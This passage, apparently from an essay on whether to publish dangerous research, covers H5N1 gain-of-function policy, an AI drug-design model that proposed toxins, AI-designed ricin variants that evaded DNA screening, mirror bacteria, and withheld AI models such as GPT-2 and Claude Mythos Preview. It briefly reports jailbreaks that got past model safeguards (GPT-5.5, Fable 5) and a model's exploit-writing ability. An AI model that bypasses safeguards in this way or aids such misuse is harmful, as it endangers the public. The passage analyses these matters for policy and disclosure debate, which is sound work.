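The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. Lipsitch argued that a change that helps one strain spread may do nothing in another, so a list of changes is a poor guide to which natural viruses are dangerous. He thought safer experiments, such as studying single viral proteins or comparing strains that already infect people, could answer most of the same questions. Influenza researchers replied that only tests of a whole virus in living animals can show whether it spreads. They also said the results had been useful in practice, because CDC scientists had consulted them when assessing H5N1 samples from Cambodia. This shows that officials used the information, but it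 is much harder to show that they would have decided differently without it.

H5N1 has since spread among wild and farmed mammals without laboratory modification, and in 2024 it reached dairy cattle in the United States. So Fouchier and Kawaoka were right that the virus could adapt to mammals. The cattle outbreak is weaker support for their experiments on airborne transmission, because the virus seems to have spread between cows mainly through milk and milking equipment.

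### From the 2014 pause to the 2017 framework

On 29 March 2012, as the NSABB began its second review, the US government announced a policy on the dual-use research it funded. Agencies had to identify risky projects involving certain dangerous pathogens and consider how to reduce the risk. The policy shifted attention from finished papers to experiments in progress, but it did not stop any particular kind of experiment.

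A series of accidents led to stricter measures. In the summer of 2014, besides the H5N1 mix-up, the CDC may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten, leaving eight on influenza and three on MERS. The pause applied only to funding, so scientists could still publish work they had finished.

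The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review framework. If a funding agency thought proposed research was likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen, it had to send the proposal to a panel at the health department. By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. It allowed Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose papers had started the dispute, to continue their work.

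The number may be so small because few scientists proposed work of this kind, perhaps expecting trouble, or because agencies referred too few proposals. The NIH did not refer bat coronavirus experiments it had funded in Wuhan, reasoning that nobody had shown those viruses could infect people. That decision became a political controversy after the Covid-19 pandemic began. The framework also exempted surveillance and vaccine development, and it left agencies to decide what was "reasonably anticipated" to result from an experiment.

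### The ban on funding, 2025 to 2026

In May 2024 the government published a broader policy that combined the rules on dual-use research with those on pandemic pathogens. The NIH planned to apply it from 6 May 2025 (NIH, 2025). On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The NIH withdrew its plan, and the replacement took more than fourteen months.

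The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for experiments that seek any of seven outcomes, or run a substantial risk of them, if the results could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. Earlier policies concentrated on listed pathogens or those that might cause a pandemic, but this one covers any biological agent. The 2011 H5N1 experiments would almost certainly fall under the ban.

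A proposal that might have one of these outcomes goes to a new independent review body, which can recommend funding only if it concludes that the work falls outside the ban. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The ban is official policy, but much of the system for applying it was new or incomplete when the policy came out. The review body was due in October 2026. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier date and says that projects NIH has already flagged will stay on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist. In August, NIH also proposed new laboratory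 safety rules for all biological hazards and took public comments until 19 October (NIH's *Request for Comment*, 2026).

The suspension has reached well beyond influenza. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told the outlet that the policy is so uncertain in practice that it could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officials told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government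 should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

The policy is much less strict about publication. It says journals "should consider" review procedures for potentially dangerous work, and that editors "could consider" examining such manuscripts more strictly than usual. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and any conditions attached to their funding. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, adds that the government does not intend to impede publication.

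The policy does take publication into account at an earlier stage. Its definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard, so an agency could refuse to fund an experiment partly because the results would be dangerous to know. There would then be no paper to redact. A funded project may also have a plan that requires the scientists to alert a journal before submitting a manuscript.

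These powers depend on federal money. American institutions that receive it must report any similar work they do with other funds, but a ban on privately funded experiments would need a new law. Laboratories abroad, such as Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Kawaoka's in Tokyo, can still do the work if another government pays for it.

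## Toxic molecules, AI-designed proteins and mirror bacteria: publishing the warning

Surveillance laboratories hoped to use the details in the H5N1 papers. The researchers in this section mainly wanted people to know that a danger existed, which takes far less detail. But a warning without evidence is easy to dismiss, so they still had to decide how much to publish.

### A drug-design model that proposed poisons

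Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses machine learning to look for new drugs. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company was invited in 2020 to tell a Swiss arms-control conference how such software might be misused. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, hosted the conference. The company's scientists had assumed that security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals did not apply to people who worked on computers.

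For a talk, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins had their software search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules it predicted would be more toxic than known ones. Both men were uncomfortable with the result and stopped without narrowing down the list or making any of the molecules. In March 2022 they described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

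Urbina and colleagues wanted to alert others in their field. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) likewise called their paper a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to discover drugs. Urbina's team also expressed concern that if a machine-designed poison harmed anyone, enthusiasm for AI-designed drugs might turn into public shaming and lower investment. Urbina and Ekins worked for a company that depended on that enthusiasm.

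The authors left the details of their method out of the paper but let the reviewers see them. In his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that the editor and reviewers then made further cuts. Spiez Laboratory had approved the manuscript before submission, but this was not an independent check, because the laboratory had invited the talk and employed one of the authors, who contributed in a personal capacity. After five months, the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the authors.

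The warning brought the company a lot of attention. More than a dozen news organisations covered it, and within months Ekins had briefed the White House, spoken to governments that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological weapons, and taken a call from the FBI. Companies and agencies proposed collaborations. Ekins still has doubts. In his slides, he credits the paper with getting more people to think about misuse, but asks "should it have even happened?" and recommends weighing benefits against risks before starting such work.

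Critics thought the warning overstated the danger. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that people could misuse the software but argued that anyone in the field already knew this. Proposing a molecule is also far from making a weapon. Software cannot reliably predict whether anyone could produce the molecule affordably and in quantity, and a weapon has to meet practical requirements that a toxicity score does not measure. A government willing to break the law already has effective agents to choose from. The conference hosts, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), welcomed the wake-up call in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, but they too noted that traditional agents would be easier to use than new ones. At an international workshop that June, where Ekins also spoke, the MIT chemist Connor Coley said that the concern was obvious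 but "should not be overblown" (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry*).

If the critics are right about how hard it is to make a weapon, the paper was less necessary but also less dangerous to publish. Their claim that everyone already knew is weaker. Urbina and Ekins were specialists, and the idea had not occurred to them until someone asked. Von Csefalvay also thought a specialist could repeat the exercise in a few hours. If so, the details left out of the paper mainly hindered people who could not have made the molecules anyway.

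Von Csefalvay worried more that the headlines might lead to rules that slowed research without stopping a determined state. The authors had suggested waiting lists for vetted users and online services that limit a model's output. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that such regulation could be premature until someone showed that the software could readily help make a weapon.

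### AI-designed proteins that passed DNA screening

Researchers who design a protein on a computer usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies screen their customers and the sequences they order. The screening software has traditionally looked for sequences similar to those of known toxins and pathogens.

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist there, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used freely available AI tools to design thousands of versions of the toxin ricin with different sequences but likely the same shape and possibly the same function. When DNA companies ran the sequences through their screening, almost all passed. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

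A White House biosecurity official brought the paper to the workshop and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this," according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The team borrowed coordinated disclosure from software security.

| Date | What the team did | Who learned of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tested versions of ricin and wrote a private report | Screening companies, officials and a few workshop participants |
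| One to two weeks later | Helped the main screening platforms issue a first fix | The same group |
| Until mid-2024 | Tested altered versions of 72 proteins and improved the fixes | Confidential partners |
| About July 2024 | Shared the problem and the fixes with the DNA industry's consortium | Member companies in several countries |
| December 2024 | Released a preprint with sensitive data removed | The public |
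| October 2025 | Published in *Science*, with more data and a way to request the rest | The public, and vetted researchers |

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the altered proteins that seemed most likely to still work. The fixes rely on resemblance to natural proteins, so Alexanian expects them to become less effective as AI tools become able to design proteins that perform a chosen function but look unlike anything in nature.

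Project Zero publishes a software flaw after 90 days at most, but this team took two years. Wittmann told Microsoft Research that they had written the first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent between eighteen months and two years working out how to release it. Some of the experts they consulted wanted full openness so that others could build defences, while others wanted the details kept secret because misuse could have severe consequences. *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, because part of the aim had been to make the work hard to reproduce.

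To settle what to publish, the authors asked how much each piece of information would help someone who could already assemble the same free tools. This test allowed them to publish more than they had in the preprint. It also left three tiers of material that they thought might save a misuser some work:

1. the altered protein sequences;
2. those sequences together with a record of which ones the screening tools had caught;
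3. the software that generated them.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, controls access to this material. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share the material. Alexanian, who works at IBBIS, says that most people at a recognisable institution with a reason for asking should qualify. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, and they can contest the decision. The rules also provide for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

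When Microsoft and IBBIS described the system in October 2025, they gave no figures for requests or refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is too strict or too lenient. Alexanian called it a pilot and hoped that people who failed to get access would explain what had gone wrong.

The US government had promised in 2011 to build a similar system for the H5N1 papers but never did. Microsoft's task was easier because the companies that most needed the information already had it, so IBBIS had to serve only researchers who wanted to check or extend the work. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, which few academic laboratories could do. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), includes an unnamed case that closely matches this one. The organisation in that case expected to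 spend staff time checking each user, and perhaps to need lawyers for the agreements and export controls. NTI also found that university developers often lack the money and staff for such schemes, while many journals require authors to share data and tools openly.

The researchers gained a paper in a leading journal and credit for a new way of publishing. But they kept the finding confidential for months while others could have reported it first, which suggests that they took the risk seriously. The delay also made the results less current. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part, pointed out in October 2025 that the AI tools in the study were already two years old, and he wanted someone to repeat it every six months. That would require much faster decisions about publication.

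### The call to stop work on mirror bacteria

No one has built a mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things make their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines because the body is slow to break them down. Some synthetic biologists hoped eventually to build a whole mirror cell.

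In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues to give up that goal. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024), they argued that a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants and escape much of their immune defence. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, and enzymes that cut up ordinary proteins work poorly on mirror ones. Most of the viruses and some of the predators that limit natural bacteria might also have no effect on it. The bacterium would struggle to digest much ordinary food, but some nutrients have no handedness, so it might survive outdoors and spread.

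Some authors had wanted to create such cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and stopped after studying the risks. Nobel laureates, immunologists and ecologists also signed, as did Kevin Esvelt, the gene-drive researcher. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They wanted nobody to make one, and wanted funders to refuse any project with that aim, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not want to restrict mirror molecules used as medicines.

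They released a technical report of about 300 pages with the article. A short warning would have limited the information hazard, but the authors were asking other scientists to abandon a line of research because of an organism that did not exist. Specialists in fields from immunology to plant disease needed to see the reasoning to check it for mistakes. The authors also had to persuade laboratories and funders in many countries, and a public appeal from 38 scientists was harder to dismiss than Szilard's private letters in 1939.

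Publishing the warning drew attention to a possible catastrophe and gave an idea to anyone who wanted to cause one. This is easier to defend than publishing the H5N1 work, because the H5N1 researchers had already made the virus, while building a mirror bacterium would take a large, skilled effort over many years. Its makers also could not expect to be safe from it. For now, well-meaning researchers are more likely than attackers to build one, and silence would not have stopped them.

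The warning led to several meetings. At a conference in California in February 2025, held fifty years after the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, many participants endorsed a statement against creating mirror life unless research showed that it would not pose severe risks. Scientists met again that year at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester to discuss which research to restrict. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, but its recommendations do not bind governments.

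The hardest question is which research to restrict. A mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery that builds proteins in cells, could make mirror medicines more cheaply, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. A ban on mirror cells alone would still allow this work, but extending it to mirror ribosomes would hinder the development of those medicines. Some researchers fear that funders will avoid the whole field to be safe.

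Others object that the danger is speculative. A mirror bacterium might starve in the wild or grow too slowly to cause disease, and the immune system might recognise more of it than the signatories expect. Nobody can test this safely with a living mirror cell, though researchers can test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules. Critics also say it is too early to restrict a technology that may be decades away. But an early halt would disrupt little, because no laboratory has a finished organism and nobody depends on one yet. The signatories also gave up more than Urbina and colleagues did, since some abandoned a long-term research goal.

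### Genome models trained without some viruses

Developers of genome models, which learn patterns from DNA much as language models learn from text, have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data, before there is a result to publish. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, made its model Evo 2 freely available, but it had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. As a result, the model performed poorly on those viruses. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) had listed this kind of exclusion as something that "might prevent" dangerous designs.

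The safeguard applies only to the data that developers leave out of training. Scientists have since used genome models to help generate new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that this raised concern about applying similar methods to small viruses that could cause a pandemic. Much of the excluded data is public, and early evidence suggests that training a model on such data later can restore some of the missing ability. Excluding the data therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't hide any information. In February 2026, biosecurity researchers proposed sorting biological data into five levels and restricting access to the most worrying data, while leaving most data open.

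### Measuring how much chatbots help novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence that a barrier to misuse was already weakening. The study compared people with little biology experience who could use several AI models with others who had only the internet. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, and 47 with scientific and programming experience did coding tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

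AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of "4.16 times as accurate" is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. All the tasks were done on a computer, so the study does not show whether the same people could do the work in a laboratory.

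The paper also reports that 89.6% of those using AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That figure could include people who met a refusal and did not mention it.

In their impact statement, the authors acknowledge that the paper is an attention hazard, because it shows that an AI model can replace some of the expertise that novices used to need. They defend publication under a principle they call "informed openness", arguing that concealing the result would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who write rules and build safeguards. They say they left out operational detail and reported only combined results.

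This defence is stronger than the one for printing the H5N1 details, because officials and AI developers can act on the overall result without seeing any dangerous answers. The added attention hazard is probably small, since Anthropic had already reported that its own models helped novices in similar trials. But overall results make it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous the tasks were. The authors also had an interest in showing that the problem matters, since most worked at Scale AI, which tests AI models commercially, or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that develops such tests.

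## Language models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

Zhang and colleagues could report how much AI helped novices without printing any dangerous answers. A company that releases a language model has a harder problem, because people might misuse the model itself. Several AI developers have therefore announced a new model, warned of its dangers and kept it from the public.

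### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

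OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of GPT-2, with about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision. It knew that other researchers could build a copy, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

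The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model, on the grounds that fake media had never been easier to make and people had never relied more on social media for the truth. The digital-rights group EFF welcomed a debate about the risks but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile it gave four research institutions managed access to the larger versions so they could study them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI also monitored websites and forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but nobody attempting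 it, and those discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this discussion to news coverage of the announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. The announcement therefore created an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, though apparently a weak one. They acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

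Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for causes such as white supremacy and jihadism. In a survey by Cornell University, another partner, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

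OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but conceded that this was too low for the detector to be used alone. For example, if a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 articles and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full GPT-2 model. Other organisations had already released larger models, so withholding this one protected very little. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

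### One student holds back and two others publish

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, described his own copy of the full model in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* and planned to release it. Solaiman and colleagues record that he changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In a follow-up post, Leahy explained that he was persuaded by an argument about precedent more than about GPT-2 itself. He believed that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. He thought ignoring OpenAI's request, even over a model that was probably harmless, would make those norms harder to establish.

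Other circumstances made it easier for Leahy to agree. OpenAI's staff talked with him at length, whereas Szilard had sent Joliot-Curie one tentative letter. OpenAI had already published the discovery, so he was not giving up credit for being first, and tests suggested that his copy was much weaker than the original. In 2020 he returned to open release by co-founding EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built large language models and gave them away. He argued that safety researchers needed models they could examine, and that withholding these models would achieve little because companies already had better ones.

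His restraint over GPT-2 delayed a public copy by about two months. In August 2019 two Brown University graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-size model they had built with two Brown researchers. *OpenGPT-2* says they wanted others to be able to build on the model and improve it. It also points out that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, yet the students had copied it with no previous experience of language modelling. They thought that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

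That month OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One release was enough to make the others' restraint ineffective, an example of the unilateralist's curse. The release also roughly tested OpenAI's fears, because a similar model had been public for more than two months by November, when OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. But few people may have used the students' model, and two months is a short time to organise a disinformation campaign.

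Their most lasting contribution was probably OpenWebText, the training data they assembled because OpenAI had withheld its own. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month.

### When secrecy began to pay

OpenAI never sold GPT-2, but in March 2019, a month after announcing the model, it created a company that could take investors' money. In 2020 it offered the much larger GPT-3 as a paid online service instead of releasing it for download. OpenAI gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, smaller organisations could use a model that was too large and costly for them to run, and OpenAI could cut off people who misused it.

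By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding far more. Its technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety at the time, though he expected this to change.

A company that sells access to a model has to guard its weights, the file of parameters that anyone with enough computing power could run. If they leak, competitors can copy the product and nobody can prevent misuse. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

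Companies therefore now have both safety and commercial reasons for the same kind of secrecy, so a refusal to publish weights or methods is weak evidence of a company's motives. Giving up sales is stronger evidence. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it only for research, saying it did not want to speed up the race to build more capable models. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly became the best-known company in the field. Anthropic did not offer Claude to the public until March 2023, and the decision to wait probably cost it a great deal.

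### Research groups that chose silence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, went further than these companies. In November 2018 it announced that most of its new results would stay private unless its researchers specifically decided to publish them. They feared that an idea about safety might also help others build powerful AI sooner. They also wanted to think freely without first checking whether each idea was safe to share.

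By late 2020, MIRI's leaders thought the research they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In early 2024, the institute announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. The unpublished work led to no visible breakthrough, but outsiders can't tell whether it contained anything dangerous or any useful ideas that others could have developed. Secrecy also kept other researchers from learning in detail why the work had failed.

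Leahy tried a more selective approach at Conjecture, an AI safety company he co-founded in 2022. The company published rules that classified each project as secret, private or public and limited who could know about it. The written rules gave employees and outsiders a standard to hold the company to, though outsiders could not check whether it followed them.

### Why companies build what they warn about

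Anthropic describes AI as potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls its own decision to build AI a bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders, where they can study the most capable models and influence how others behave. OpenAI has argued that releasing models one after another gives society time to adapt to each. Both companies also expect AI to greatly benefit science and medicine.

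"Coming regardless" is the claim that others will find the result anyway, applied to a whole technology. It is plausible when several rich companies are competing, but every company that acts on it adds to the competition and makes it more likely to be true. It also gives a company little reason to stop. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened a commitment to pause development or delay a release when its safety measures were inadequate. The new policy also considers competition, on the grounds that one company's restraint may achieve little if others carry on. Joliot-Curie had similarly wanted any agreement on fission to cover every capable laboratory.

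### Claude Mythos Preview

In late March 2026, security researchers discovered that Anthropic had accidentally left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to the public. One was a draft announcement of a new model. According to Digital Watch, the company confirmed that the model existed and moved its official announcement up to 7 April.

Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work, and the ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning. Digital Watch reports that Anthropic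 engineers with no formal security training could ask for an exploit in the evening and have a working one by morning. Researchers also used the model to look for weaknesses in encryption.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

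More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired at the announcement. For many of them, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. A hash does not reveal the document, but once the document is public, anyone can check that it matches the hash. Anthropic could therefore prove later what it knew in April, much as Breit's committee preserved the original dates of withheld physics papers.

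Anthropic's 22 May update on *Project Glasswing* shows how much work remained after the model found a flaw. The partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model reported 6,202 more at those levels. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had rated them. If the same share holds for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious flaws.

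Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Most maintainers still had weeks left before the usual 90-day deadline, but some were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

### Who could share the findings

At first, Glasswing's partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, so a company that found a flaw could not freely warn others that might have the same one. In mid-May, Anthropic began telling partners they could share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, journalists or the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure practices.

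An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that partners had asked for the original confidentiality because they did not want to expose sensitive findings or become targets for attackers (Babu, in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). Quartz (2026) reports that lawmakers and others had argued that the restrictions disadvantaged smaller organisations. On 18 May Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". Wider criticism may have contributed to the change, but his letter cannot have caused it, because Anthropic had begun telling partners about it the week before.

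The new rules did not help organisations that wanted to use the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) noted in April that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States felt disadvantaged because almost all the organisations with access were American. Even CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, reportedly had no access then. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants from over 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

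### The charge that warnings are marketing

Some critics think companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products. In 2019 a former OpenAI intern discussed accusations that the laboratory had withheld GPT-2 to create hype (KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019)). Seven years later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar charge about Mythos Preview, a model from its direct competitor Anthropic. He said "fear-based marketing" was an effective way to justify keeping control of AI, and compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells shelters for $100 million. That figure matches the value of the free use Anthropic was offering its partners, who would have to pay once it ran out.

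The warning drew attention. On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of major banks to discuss the risk. Fortune (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round in May and that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in early June. Anthropic's other products were also selling well, so it is unclear how much of that value came from Mythos.

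But a warning can be good publicity and still be true. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before. EFF complained that OpenAI had not supported its warning about GPT-2, but it would be hard to say the same of Mythos Preview. OpenAI also reserved the riskiest cyber abilities of its next model for vetted users, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger was mostly advertising.

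Anthropic made a real but limited sacrifice by giving up two months of public sales of its strongest model. During those months, many of the world's largest technology companies tried the model and came to depend on it.

### Public release and the government's intervention

Comparable models reached the public sooner than Anthropic's plans implied, though with restrictions on how people could use them.

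| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners |
| Late April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards; vetted users, with fewer |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5); vetted partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls on both | No customers |
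| 26 June | The government partly relaxes the controls | Selected US organisations (Mythos 5 only) |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access after the controls end | The public (Fable 5); vetted partners (Mythos 5) |

Transformer describes GPT-5.5 as almost as capable of carrying out a cyberattack as Mythos Preview. OpenAI relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. The AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards across a range of dangerous tasks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, argued that developers should not be the ones to decide whether such models are safe to release.

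Anthropic's position changed quickly. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. The company said that its staff, two governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, so it may have been waiting for the final results when it wrote the 2 June statement. It also had commercial reasons to hurry, because a rival's model was on sale and a stock market listing was ahead.

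On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. Officials had used export controls in the 1990s to keep Bernstein's encryption program off the internet, but this order applied to a product already on sale.

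The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify some software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic said that several weaker models could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it objected that the order gave no details. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and transparent rules. Because the government did not publish its evidence, outsiders had to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of how serious the problem was.

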